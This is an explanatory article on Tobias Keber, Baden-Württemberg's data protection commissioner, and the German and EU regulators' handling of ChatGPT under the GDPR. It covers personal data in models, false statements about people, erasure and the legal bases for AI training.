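# Tobias Keber on ChatGPT, generative AI and the GDPR

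## Keber's office and the inquiries into ChatGPT

Tobias Keber is the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, a state of about eleven million people in south-west Germany. He was a professor of media law before he took office on 1 July 2023, and he co-wrote a commentary on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In 2026 he also chairs the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. He mainly enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has governed what companies and public bodies in the EU may do with information about people. The GDPR makes no exception for generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI.

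Keber sometimes speaks on this subject personally, sometimes through his office and sometimes for the DSK. His interviews do not commit anyone to a position. In its papers, the office explains to companies in its state how it interprets the law. DSK papers set out positions agreed by authorities across the country.

### The office in Stuttgart

Keber's authority, the Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit (LfDI), has supervised private companies only since 2011. The interior ministry did that work until the European Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Germany's arrangements fell short of EU requirements, as Keber recounts in the office's annual report, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025). He also counts 22 tasks in the report that Article 57 GDPR gives to an authority like his. The office gives advice, looks into complaints, demands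 information, orders data processing to be changed or stopped, and issues fines. It recently fined a car dealer 120,000 euros after the dealer's discarded copies of customers' identity cards and driving licences fell off a waste lorry. The office's powers are limited to Baden-Württemberg. A company in Munich answers to the Bavarian authority, and a federal ministry to the federal commissioner.

Complaints to Keber's office rose from 3,817 in 2023 to 4,034 in 2024 and 7,673 in 2025, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *41. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. From 2023 to 2025, consultations, excluding those by telephone, fell from 1,682 to 934, and inspections fell from 71 to 33. Keber writes in the foreword that complaints and more complex tasks now fill the office's capacity, and that losing the posts for a schools project had strained its advisory work. The drop in consultations is probably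 the more worrying figure for a regulator that wants to reach companies before they buy a chatbot.

*Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen* (Scheibchen, 2026) reports that the state's coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats plans to cut 27 of the office's 67.5 full-time posts over three years. Other parts of the central administration would lose five per cent. The government justifies the cut by saying that Germany is about to concentrate data protection supervision, perhaps with the federal commissioner. Federal and state leaders agreed in December 2025 to reform the supervision of private bodies by the end of 2027, but so far the state offices still have all their duties.

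Keber says that he needs six more posts and that the planned staff cut would take a "chainsaw" to the right to complain. In *Mehr Aufgaben, größere Arbeitslast, viel weniger Personal* (2026), his office, the LfDI Baden-Württemberg, calls the plan a breach of EU law, arguing that the GDPR requires member states to give their data protection authorities the staff they need. The finance committee still approved the budget on 12 November 2026, and the state parliament plans to vote on 16 December.

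### Language models and the GDPR's basic terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. When a user then types a request, called a prompt, the trained model produces an answer. The law firm Scheja und Partner (2024), which commented on one of the state office's papers, describes the same sequence of training data, learning and prompt.

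The model works with tokens, which are word fragments stored as numbers. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller lied"). The model assembles "gelogen" from "gel" and "ogen". In another context, it would add "b" to "gel" to form "gelb" ("yellow").

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names and descriptions that let others work out who is meant. Data about health, religion, ethnic origin and a few other matters has extra protection. "Processing" covers nearly anything done with data, from collecting to deleting it.

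Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 GDPR. Consent is one, but the important one for AI companies is "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests, or someone else's, against those of the people whose data they process.

The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for that processing. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. If a firm in Stuttgart has a chatbot draft letters to its customers, the firm is the controller for the customers' data, and the chatbot's provider may be its processor. If the provider also uses those letters to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that use because it is processing the data for its own purpose.

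Data subject rights let people ask what data a controller holds about them, have errors corrected, demand erasure and object to certain uses. Legislators wrote these rights with files and databases in mind, and much of the trouble with ChatGPT began when regulators asked OpenAI how anyone could exercise them.

### The questions of 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023 it provisionally banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024) lists the grounds as too little transparency, no recognisable legal basis for training, no assurance that the data were correct, and weak protection of minors. According to a parliamentary paper of the Deutscher Bundestag (2023), ChatGPT was back online in Italy on 29 April, after OpenAI revised its website and the age check for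 new Italian users. The Garante lifted the ban but kept its investigation open.

A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the data protection authority of that country, but OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so every national authority could act. France's regulator opened a procedure after five complaints, and Spain's opened an inquiry. In Germany, the states were responsible and coordinated their review in the DSK. Thuringia's authority wanted to know about data sources, algorithms and any transfer to third parties with commercial interests, and warned against hasty verdicts (TLfDI, 2023).

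The German authorities used a shared questionnaire, which Schleswig-Holstein published on 19 April 2023. Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate were among the states that sent it to OpenAI, according to DataGuidance's *ULD publishes questionnaire sent to OpenAI on ChatGPT*. In The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*, an AFP story, Schleswig-Holstein's commissioner Marit Hansen said the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for risky processing. They also asked whether OpenAI told people about their rights to access, correct and delete data, and how people could exercise those rights. They were particularly concerned about minors' data. OpenAI had until 11 June to reply.

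The Decoder's *German data protection authorities take action against OpenAI* reports that Dieter Kugelmann, who headed the German taskforce on AI, told the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, "We have to know where the data comes from." Kugelmann said that ChatGPT could not go on as before and would face a ban if there was no legal basis for the training data.

Baden-Württemberg went public on 24 April 2023. Keber had not yet arrived, and Jan Wacke was running the office as interim head. The announcement, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA statement on request to OpenAI*, was that the office had asked OpenAI for information in order to judge whether ChatGPT complied with the GDPR. Any provider that processes personal data, the office argued, must explain three things:

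- how it processes the data;
- for what purpose;
- what it does to protect the rights of the people concerned.

The office added that it was seeking a common European position. It did not accuse OpenAI of anything, and the GDPR places the same burden on every controller that the office placed on the company.

OpenAI answered, but its answers raised new questions, according to the law firm Loschelder's *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023). On 26 October 2023 Rhineland-Palatinate announced a second request. IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023) reports that the request contained 79 questions and emphasised specially protected data such as race, religion and health. Legitimate interests alone do not justify processing such data, which makes it hard for a company that trains on text from the open web to comply.

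Keber was in charge by the time the state office next wrote about the matter at length, in its annual report for 2023. The office observed that opinions of the chatbot ranged from chattering parrot to the threshold of superhuman intelligence, but said that existing law applied either way and that OpenAI had to answer the regulators' questions. It said the German and European authorities would examine the data OpenAI had trained on, what users type in about themselves and others, and the personal data that ChatGPT itself generates. An answer about a person can therefore be a data protection matter even if nobody ever typed the same sentence into a database. The authorities also meant to settle who is responsible when a third party uses ChatGPT for its own purposes.

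### The European taskforce

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023. The taskforce had no power to decide cases. According to the law firm activeMind.legal, its members drafted a common questionnaire for their dealings with OpenAI so that the national authorities would coordinate their approach. Keber's office supported the work of this taskforce and of the DSK's own taskforce on AI.

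On 23 May 2024 the EDPB adopted the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. The national investigations were still running, so the members offered only preliminary views that they could all agree on.

OpenAI relied on legitimate interests for scraping, the automated copying of web pages, and for cleaning the data and training on it. The taskforce left the question of whether this was lawful to the pending investigations. It did name steps that could tip the balance in a company's favour, such as setting precise criteria for what to collect, excluding sources like public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It was stricter about specially protected data, noting that public access to a web page does not show that the person concerned meant to make the information public.

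The taskforce takes fairness to mean that a company may not pass its own risks on to its users. OpenAI could not escape responsibility for the personal data users type in by making them answerable for it in its terms. People will enter such data anyway, so OpenAI has to plan for it.

The taskforce was more lenient on transparency. A company that scrapes the web usually cannot notify every person whose data it collects, and the GDPR has an exception for such cases. The exception does not cover ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI must tell them that it may use their prompts for training.

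The taskforce's members had the most difficulty with accuracy. A language model produces likely text, which may be false, yet users tend to take its answers as fact, including answers about people. The taskforce therefore wanted OpenAI to explain clearly how ChatGPT generates answers and how unreliable they can be. It added that such a warning helps with transparency but does not by itself satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle, and it did not say what would.

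### Dublin takes the lead

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary began providing ChatGPT in the EU, and the GDPR's "one-stop shop" began to apply. Under this rule, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads on cross-border cases, which for OpenAI is the Irish Data Protection Commission. The taskforce remained the forum for national investigations into what OpenAI had done before that date.

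This reduced the leverage of Keber's office. People in Baden-Württemberg can still complain to it about ChatGPT, but the Irish data protection authority leads the case, and Keber's office is one of many supervisory authorities concerned. It keeps its full powers over companies, schools and town halls in the state that use the chatbot, and most of its later guidance on AI is addressed to them.

No outcome of the German inquiry has been published. Digital Policy Alert's *Rheinland-Palatinate data protection authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's personal data processing practices* lists the case as under deliberation, and the latest event it records is the request of 26 October 2023. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also sent its file to the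 Irish authority to pursue anything that had continued after the move. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

A new dispute opened in the late summer of 2026, when OpenAI wrote advertising into its European privacy policy. It concerns the free version and ChatGPT Go. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, sets out the options:

| Option | Data that OpenAI uses | Legal basis |
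|---|---|---|
| Personalised advertising | Account data, content, usage and device data, earlier chats | Consent |
| Generic advertising | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interests |
| Free without advertising, with extra restrictions | Not described in detail | Not described in detail |

Two German authorities responded at the start of October. LfD Niedersachsen (2026), Lower Saxony's data protection authority, warned on 1 October of the data protection risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots, and Hamburg's commissioner also published a notice. Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI would personalise advertising by building personality profiles from past and present chats, and that users would have to opt in. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels, so a profile based on old conversations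 can be far more intimate than one based on shopping habits. Generic advertising involves no profile, according to OpenAI, but still draws on the current conversation. Because it rests on legitimate interests, OpenAI does not have to ask users for consent first.

Stiftung Datenschutz, a German foundation for data protection, names only Lower Saxony and Hamburg in its account. It does not mention Keber's office or the DSK under his chairmanship.

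### What Keber has said by name

Keber has made few direct statements about OpenAI or ChatGPT. The demand that OpenAI answer the regulators' questions comes from a chapter of his office's annual report written in the office's voice. In his signed foreword to that report, he discusses AI in general and refers to the office's discussion paper, *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023).

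The same annual report contains one practical judgement on ChatGPT. It concerns fAIrchat, a module that a state teacher-training centre was developing to sit between a school's learning platform and ChatGPT so that no metadata about pupils reach OpenAI. Under the contract terms, OpenAI would not use the pupils' inputs to improve its models. The office considered classroom use defensible if teachers also told pupils in words they understood not to enter personal data, could read the prompts afterwards, and checked at least a sample of them. The larger inquiry into OpenAI was still open at the time.

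In an early 2026 interview, published in English by heise online as *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*, Keber spoke as DSK chair. He criticised the European Commission for using a fast-track procedure to reopen basic questions, including the definition of personal data and the legal basis for training AI. He also said the DSK had found a gap in the reform plans. Manufacturers could bear more responsibility for designing products that comply with data protection law, he said, so that small and medium-sized companies would no longer carry the main burden when choosing and using them. He did not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT.

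## Personal data inside a model and false statements about people

The maker of a language model has duties under the GDPR for the finished model only if the model holds personal data. Storing such a model or copying it to another server counts as processing and needs a legal basis, and data subject rights extend to the model. Even if the model holds no personal data, the GDPR still applies to the training data, to what users type in and to what the chatbot answers.

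### Hamburg, Copenhagen and Stuttgart

On 15 July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the position that large language models contain no personal data. On this view, a model keeps only word fragments and the statistical links between them, so the sentence about Mia Müller is no longer in it. Three days later, Keber (2024) quoted the authority's conclusions in his talk *KI, Datenschutz und öffentliche Verwaltung*. The authority concluded that storing a model is not processing, and that people can direct their rights of access, correction and erasure at the inputs and outputs of a system that uses the model, but not at the model itself. It also concluded that those outputs must comply with the GDPR.

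Denmark's authority had reached a similar result in October 2023. According to the *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionspapier*, the law firm Scheja und Partner's comment on the discussion paper, the authority regards a model as the aggregated result of processing personal data, much as an average salary is the result of processing individual salaries. An attack that re-identifies people may be a data breach, but in the authority's view the risk of an attack does not turn the model into personal data.

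This would help companies, which could download a model and keep it on a server without needing a legal basis for the names in its training data. A person whose telephone number the model can reproduce would have a claim only against whoever runs a chatbot on it.

Keber's office, LfDI Baden-Württemberg, did not take a side when it revised the discussion paper in October 2024. It starts from the GDPR's broad definition of personal data, under which numbers that encode information can also relate to a person. The details that identify someone may be spread across several parties, as long as somebody has or could get access to them. The office says the Hamburg and Danish view would not settle the matter, because anyone who makes a language model available must still check whether others could use it to link information to a person. It looks at the whole system, not just the model, since a user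 may extract personal data with the right prompt, and it concludes that outsiders can make such a link. Whether the provider can effectively block such prompts depends on the case.

Besides asking the model for personal data, attackers may use a membership inference attack to find out whose data were in the training set, which can itself be revealing if the set came from a clinic. In a model inversion attack, they try to recover information about the training data from what the model has learned. The office reasons that a model open to such attacks could itself be personal data. But it considers only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. Because technology changes, a model that doesn't count as personal data now may do so in a few years, so providers have to repeat the assessment regularly.

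Scheja und Partner compares the problem to encryption. An encrypted file contains no readable names either, but it remains personal data as long as someone can decrypt it with proportionate effort. An attack that can turn a model's numbers back into training text works like a decryption key. If the attack takes disproportionate effort, the data may be anonymous. The firm also cites a legal commentator who in 2023 rated the chances of a successful attack as very low. The comparison still poses a problem for Hamburg's argument from word fragments, which concerns how a model stores text and not what people can get out of it.

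Much of the firm's comment on version 1.0 of the discussion paper was critical. The office had written, without explaining why, that a model might contain personal data. It had not dealt separately with the training data, the model, the prompts and the answers, and it had left out the GDPR's accuracy principle. In version 2.0 the office links to the firm's comment in a footnote, cites the opposing authorities and discusses accuracy, but its treatment of personal data still centres on the finished model.

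### The EDPB's test

Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB for an opinion on 4 September 2024, noting that the national authorities had no common position. Its first question was whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB (2024) answered no in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December.

A model tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it cannot be anonymous, and neither can a model built to answer questions about particular people in its training data. For all other models, the EDPB observes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The data may be recoverable even if it looks nothing like the original text.

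Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Both assessments consider the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB requires this "for any data subject". Taken literally, this means that a model fails if someone can get it to reproduce one person's telephone number, even if the data of millions of others is well protected.

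The developer has to supply the evidence. Authorities should look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data before training, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's data noticeably affect the model. They should also look at audits and at tests against known attacks, though a good result shows resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried. A model that anyone can use needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

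Under the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's view can hold only as a finding about a particular model, after an authority has examined it. The discussion paper fits the opinion better, since both focus on what people can actually get out of a model. But the EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model. A filter in a chatbot may stop users from obtaining someone's address, but it doesn't protect against a stranger who has a copy of the model without the filter. This matters most for models that developers publish for download.

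### The SRB judgment

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the definition of personal data in a case unrelated to AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had passed comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. It had replaced their names with codes and kept the key. The Court held that such data may be personal for the SRB but anonymous for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people who commented. The SRB's duty to tell them about the recipient nevertheless depended on whether the data were personal for the SRB, not for Deloitte.

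For AI, this strengthens the argument that the same model can hold personal data for one company and not for another. A developer that still has the training texts can match the model's output to real people more easily than a firm that only runs the model. But the argument probably gives such a firm limited help, since its staff can type in a name and read the output. The discussion paper predates the judgment and cites the lower court's 2023 ruling, marked as not yet final. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the board was still working in February 2026 on anonymisation guidelines that would take the judgment into account.

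### When a false answer counts against the provider

A language model sometimes states something false as if it were fact, which engineers call a hallucination. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. The EDPB expressly includes inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically, and Scheja und Partner likewise considers it irrelevant whether the statement is true, as long as readers can tell who is meant.

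Article 5(1)(d) GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are processed for. LfDI Baden-Württemberg applies this duty to false statements about identifiable people. The duty does not cover statements about fictional people, such as a murderer a novelist invents with a chatbot.

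Whether the provider must answer for a false statement is a separate question, for which the office proposes its own rule. It would attribute a statement about a person to the model's provider only if the provider could reasonably expect the prompt that led to it. The office contrasts the prompt "Who is [name]?" with one that asks what [name], born on a certain date in a certain place and living in a certain city, is accused of doing on a certain day. The office does not state how the rule applies to these prompts, but the contrast makes sense only if the provider must expect the first and need not expect the second.

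The distinction is reasonable because in the second prompt the user has identified the person and supplied the accusation, so the model only has to fill in the crime. But people do type in such details when they check a prospective tenant or a job applicant, so a provider can expect many detailed prompts too. Under this rule, someone who discovers a false accusation also may not know whom to hold responsible, because that depends on which prompt produced it, and they may never find out.

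The office's other example is a wrong answer to "When is [name]'s birthday?" The office assumes that the name usually occurs many times in the model and that nobody can link it to one identifiable person. A wrong date would then not be inaccurate personal data. The office says the result could differ if the context of the prompt makes clear who is meant.

This is plausible for a Michael Müller, one of many in Germany, but not for someone with a rare name, because the name alone may identify that person. The presumption also fails for a well-known Michael Müller if most people who ask about the name mean him. How often a name appears in the training data is therefore weak evidence of whether it identifies someone. Scheja und Partner had asked whether to judge this from the provider's perspective, from that of the user who reads the answer, or by an objective standard. Version 2.0 does not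 choose among them, although the birthday example depends on that choice.

### The noyb complaints and Martin Bernklau

In April 2024 noyb, the Vienna-based group of the privacy activist Max Schrems, filed a complaint that closely resembles the birthday example. It told the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could filter answers about the person but not the birthday alone. The office's presumption would be hard to defend here, since a public figure's name normally identifies one person to readers.

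A second noyb complaint, filed with Norway's authority in March 2025, was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, and it mixed this false claim with his real home town and the real number and sex of his children. "Who is [name]?" is a prompt that a provider must expect under the discussion paper, and both the name and the true details point to Holmen. The office's rule would therefore make OpenAI responsible for the answer. Hamburg's view would do the same, since it leaves outputs subject to the GDPR. ChatGPT stopped repeating the claim after OpenAI added web search, but noyb objected that the false data might still be in the model.

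Martin Bernklau, a journalist from Tübingen, in Keber's state, asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot about himself in August 2024. Copilot described him as a child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric institution, and gave his address. Bernklau had reported on criminal trials for many years, and Copilot had apparently attributed the defendants' crimes to him. His name is uncommon, and the address left no doubt that the description referred to him.

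Copilot could search the web, so the fault may not have been in the model's parameters. This supports the office's decision to judge the whole system, because deleting Bernklau's data from the model would not have stopped Copilot from finding his court reports and misreading them again. The error also shows that a search function does not always prevent hallucinations. Microsoft, like OpenAI, runs its European business from Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally lead on a complaint about Copilot too.

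### Correcting and erasing

A language model has no entry for a person in which an administrator could correct a date of birth, as they could in a database. Many parameters contribute to every answer, and each parameter also contributes to many other answers. Scheja und Partner quotes OpenAI's privacy policy of November 2023, in which the company warned that "we may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance". The firm considers retraining the whole model without the false data the only reliable remedy, but leaves open whether the right to erasure requires this.

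Twelve experts whom Lower Saxony's authority consulted in 2024 took much the same view, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Niedersachsen* (2025). They assumed that a language model can process personal data even though it does not store its training texts, and they knew of no way to delete individual parameters selectively. They thought fine-tuning, a second round of training on selected data, could improve a model's output about people. They also recommended better output filters and training models to respond "I don't know" when they lack an answer.

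"Unlearning" is meant to make a model lose what it learned from particular data without being retrained from scratch. LfDI Baden-Württemberg mentions it in one sentence, suggesting that controllers could use it for erasure and the right to be forgotten. Scheja und Partner had criticised version 1.0 for not explaining whether unlearning works or satisfies the GDPR. Version 2.0 does not explain this either, so it is of little help to a company that has to answer an erasure request within a month.

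The office states that its discussion paper does not cover transparency or data subject rights, which it may address in later papers. In the opening slides of his July 2024 talk, Keber asked how to put transparency and these rights into practice, and he answered mostly with quotations from other authorities. On accuracy, he cited the ChatGPT taskforce's view that a warning about unreliable answers is not enough. He also cited the DSK's guidance of May 2024, which requires controllers to be able to correct false personal data in an AI application, for instance by changing the data or by fine-tuning.

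Keber also quoted the DSK's position that filtering out an unwanted answer does not generally amount to erasure, because the data behind it may remain available to the model, but can still protect the person concerned. Another slide gives the advice of Bavaria's authority for the private sector that a company must delete personal data from a model if it can do so without impairing the model as a whole. If the data emerge only in response to a particular prompt, the company may ask the person for that prompt and then retrain the model until the answer disappears. This advice is more practical than anything in the discussion paper, though it requires people to know which prompt someone else used to obtain a false statement about them.

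On transparency, Keber again cited the DSK, which says that a company buying an AI application must obtain enough information from the manufacturer to explain the processing to the people concerned, and that the manufacturer must provide suitable documentation. He added the Austrian authority's advice to tell people that a system's answers can be misleading or false. The slides do not give his own position on how much a provider must do when correction is technically impossible.

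LfD Niedersachsen goes further and asks legislators for AI-specific rules on access and erasure that take technical feasibility into account. Such rules would give companies more certainty, but they could also weaken the right to erasure for the systems from which data is hardest to erase. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's annual report, the DSK called for new legal bases for AI in December 2025 but also stressed that developers and operators must ensure transparency and data subject rights.

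### The erasure action of 2025

Keber's office has done more on erasure in general. It proposed erasure as the subject of the EDPB's 2025 coordinated enforcement action, under the name "Swabian Kehrwoche for Europe", after the local custom of taking weekly turns to sweep the stairs. The action began in March with 32 authorities. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 began by gathering facts. Keber's office questioned public bodies and companies in Baden-Württemberg, particularly in health and education.

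The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 answered. Most of these had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. According to the EDPB, almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Seventeen authorities found controllers with missing or incomplete procedures for handling requests, and half had concerns about personal data in back-up copies. Because authorities chose their own samples and many controllers answered voluntarily, the figures are more useful for identifying common problems than for measuring how widespread they are.

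The seven recurring problems in the results all arise with ordinary files, where the controller can at least find the data, and not with language models. The problem closest to that of chatbots is anonymisation, which many controllers use instead of deletion. Some only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which the EDPB does not accept as erasure. Much the same objection applies to a chatbot provider that uses a filter to hide a false statement but leaves it in the model.

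## When training on personal data is lawful

A company that trains a language model on text about people needs a legal basis, even if the finished model holds no personal data. Keber's office, LfDI Baden-Württemberg, explains which bases it considers usable in a discussion paper first published on 7 November 2023. The paper is meant to help companies, associations and public bodies in the state apply the GDPR to their own projects. The office calls it a "living document" and stresses that none of its points are final.

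After practitioners and members of the public sent comments, the office published version 2.0 on 17 October 2024. The office warned that this version might also soon need updating, because it expected more national and European guidance. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 two months later.

The main change from version 1.0 to version 2.0 concerns legitimate interests. The balancing section of version 1.0, available in English as LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Legal bases in data protection for the use of artificial intelligence* (2023), deals with language models in one sentence, warning that training one could interfere more with people's rights than training a traditional statistical model. Version 2.0 repeats the warning but adds several arguments in developers' favour, a longer list of factors to weigh, and worked examples on language models and driver assistance systems. It also distinguishes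 more carefully between the phases of an AI project.

### Five phases

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | A developer downloads web pages or takes pictures with a camera |
| Training | The developer trains the model and may later fine-tune it |
| Providing | A company offers the system to others, for instance through user accounts |
| Using | A person or organisation enters data and receives an answer |
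| Using the results | An organisation adds a name and address to a drafted letter, or stores a diagnosis |

Each phase needs its own legal basis because the controller, the purpose and the risk can change between phases. If a publisher gives a developer texts, the publisher needs a legal basis for sharing them and the developer needs one for training on them. German lawyers call this the double-door model. The office advises the developer to have the publisher guarantee by contract that the data are lawful.

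A legal basis for one phase of processing may not apply to another. For example, the GDPR allows processing to protect someone's vital interests. This could cover a doctor who uses an AI system on an unresponsive emergency patient, but the office can hardly imagine an emergency that would require training a system.

A provider needs a legal basis for offering a model that still contains personal data, and a separate legal basis for training on users' input. In the last phase, a drafted letter may not relate to a specific person until a clerk adds a name. The clerk's employer then needs a legal basis for linking the text to that person.

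### Consent, contract and reuse

Developers usually cannot rely on consent for scraped data because they do not know the people concerned and cannot ask them. A company can ask its own customers, but they may withdraw their consent at any time. The company must then erase their data unless another legal basis or an exception applies. If it has already trained a model on the data, erasure could impair the model, and separating out one person's records may take disproportionate effort.

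Consent must also be informed, which is difficult when even experts cannot fully trace how a neural network processes data. The office thinks a company can partly make up for this by telling people who the controller is and what the data will be used for. The office has fewer reservations about consent for account and usage data that the company does not use for training.

A contract justifies processing someone's data only if the company cannot fulfil its agreement with that person without it. The office gives the example of someone who commissions a voice generator trained on their own voice. The contract can justify training that generator on the recordings, but not using them to improve the provider's general model, since that would at most be useful for the contract rather than necessary. Two parties also cannot agree to process a third person's data, so a contract is no basis for scraping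 the web.

Companies often want to train on data they hold for another purpose, such as fulfilling orders. Article 6(4) GDPR requires the new purpose to be compatible with the original one. The office looks at how closely the purposes are connected and whether the people concerned could reasonably expect the new use. Someone who emailed a shop about a late parcel probably did not expect the email to be used for training.

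Lawyers disagree about whether compatible reuse also needs a separate legal basis. In version 1.0, the office said it did, while noting the dispute. In version 2.0, the office moved the dispute to a footnote but still told companies to check whether they have such a basis. Both versions cite an article on legal bases for AI training that Keber and Daniel Maslewski published in the journal *RDV* in 2023.

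Reusing personal data is easier in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under official supervision. Article 59 allows reuse there for certain purposes in the public interest if developers meet a long list of conditions. Keber told heise online that each project has a plan, milestones and a fixed end, and that companies receive a final report on what is permissible. Scientific research also has privileges under the GDPR, but the office does not count all AI training as research. To count, the work must benefit the public and use a method that others can trace. A hospital that later uses a system developed through such research needs a new legal basis.

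### Legitimate interests and language models

That leaves legitimate interests as the main basis for private developers. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks. To rely on it, a developer must meet three conditions laid down by the Court of Justice.

First, the developer must have a legitimate interest. This is easy to show, since a commercial interest in a better product is enough, as is an interest in offering a chatbot that helps users. An interest in building a system that the AI Act prohibits does not count. The office advises developers to describe their interest precisely, because this makes the risks easier to assess and can help them in the balancing test.

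Second, the processing must be necessary. A developer may not use personal data if anonymised or synthetic data would serve its goal just as well, and otherwise it may use only as much as it needs. The office's worked example on language models does not apply this condition, although it is difficult for a company that copies much of the web to meet. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, names donated data, consent and the developer's own collections as alternatives to scraping, but concedes that none would provide the same breadth. Whether scraping is necessary therefore depends on how capable a model the developer may aim for, and the office does not say who decides that.

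Third, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's. The office rejects a blanket answer for all language models because they differ too much. It gives developers credit for a model's concrete benefits, its free availability to the public and effective measures against dangerous uses. It also considers it important that developers are not targeting individuals. They want the model to learn how language works and, unlike someone building a profile, are not trying to find out about a particular person.

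The office adds that a large training set may make it less likely that anyone can identify a particular person. Information that occurs only once, and that the developer does not train on repeatedly, will probably not reappear unchanged in an answer. The argument does not cover information that occurs many times, such as a report about a private person's trial, which can appear on dozens of pages because news sites copy each other. Ruschemeier notes that models memorise duplicated text most often, that some memorisation remains after developers remove part of the duplicates, and that larger models memorise more.

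Against this, the office weighs the lack of transparency of language models and people's resulting loss of control over their data in the training set. Children need special protection. The amount of data, its sensitivity and the number of people affected also matter.

Reasonable expectations can support either side. The office thinks people may have to expect others to reuse what they publish online, because the public knows about recent technical progress. In its view, this depends on the type of website, any access restrictions and the purpose of the model. The assessment can change if someone other than the person concerned published the information, and a politician must expect more publicity than a private person.

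The office concludes that legitimate interests are a particularly suitable legal basis for most AI processing but offer only limited legal certainty. A developer who follows the paper carefully could still lose in court, because a judge may weigh the same factors differently.

### Objections from legal scholars

Ruschemeier agrees that legitimate interests are the only plausible basis for scraping, but doubts that they are sufficient. Ruschemeier argues that typical internet users neither expect nor want their posts to be used to train models for someone else's profit, especially posts that are decades old or since deleted. Scraping also affects almost everyone online, and German constitutional law treats an interference as more serious if it affects many people who have given no cause for it. Ruschemeier also doubts that saving money is a legitimate interest. In 2023 the Court of Justice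 held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, even though the advertising financed a free service.

The discussion paper allows a partial reply, because the office also weighs how many people are affected and what they expect. A developer who trains on deleted posts could therefore lose under its test too. The advertising judgment also concerned the profiling of individual users, which the office distinguishes from language model training. But the office's view that technical progress changes what people must expect is weak. Tsakiliotis, in *Die Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten zum Training von KI-Systemen aufgrund „berechtigter Interessen“*, warns that dominant companies can create such expectations through their own, possibly unlawful, practices. As more companies scraped data, it would become harder for people to object that they had not expected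 it.

Tsakiliotis would require consent whenever a developer is already in contact with the people concerned. A platform can easily ask its users, and doing so interferes less with their rights, so training without consent would fail the necessity condition. Developers could rely on legitimate interests only for public data from third-party sources. The office could answer that consent is not equally effective, because users may withdraw it, which may force the developer to erase data and impair the model. That is reasonable for a finished model, but it does not explain why a platform could not ask before training begins.

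Tsakiliotis also criticises the balancing itself, because developers are the first to decide whether their own interests prevail. They may be justifying a business decision they have already made. If users must object to prevent training, the design of the objection form strongly influences how many do, and experience suggests that few will.

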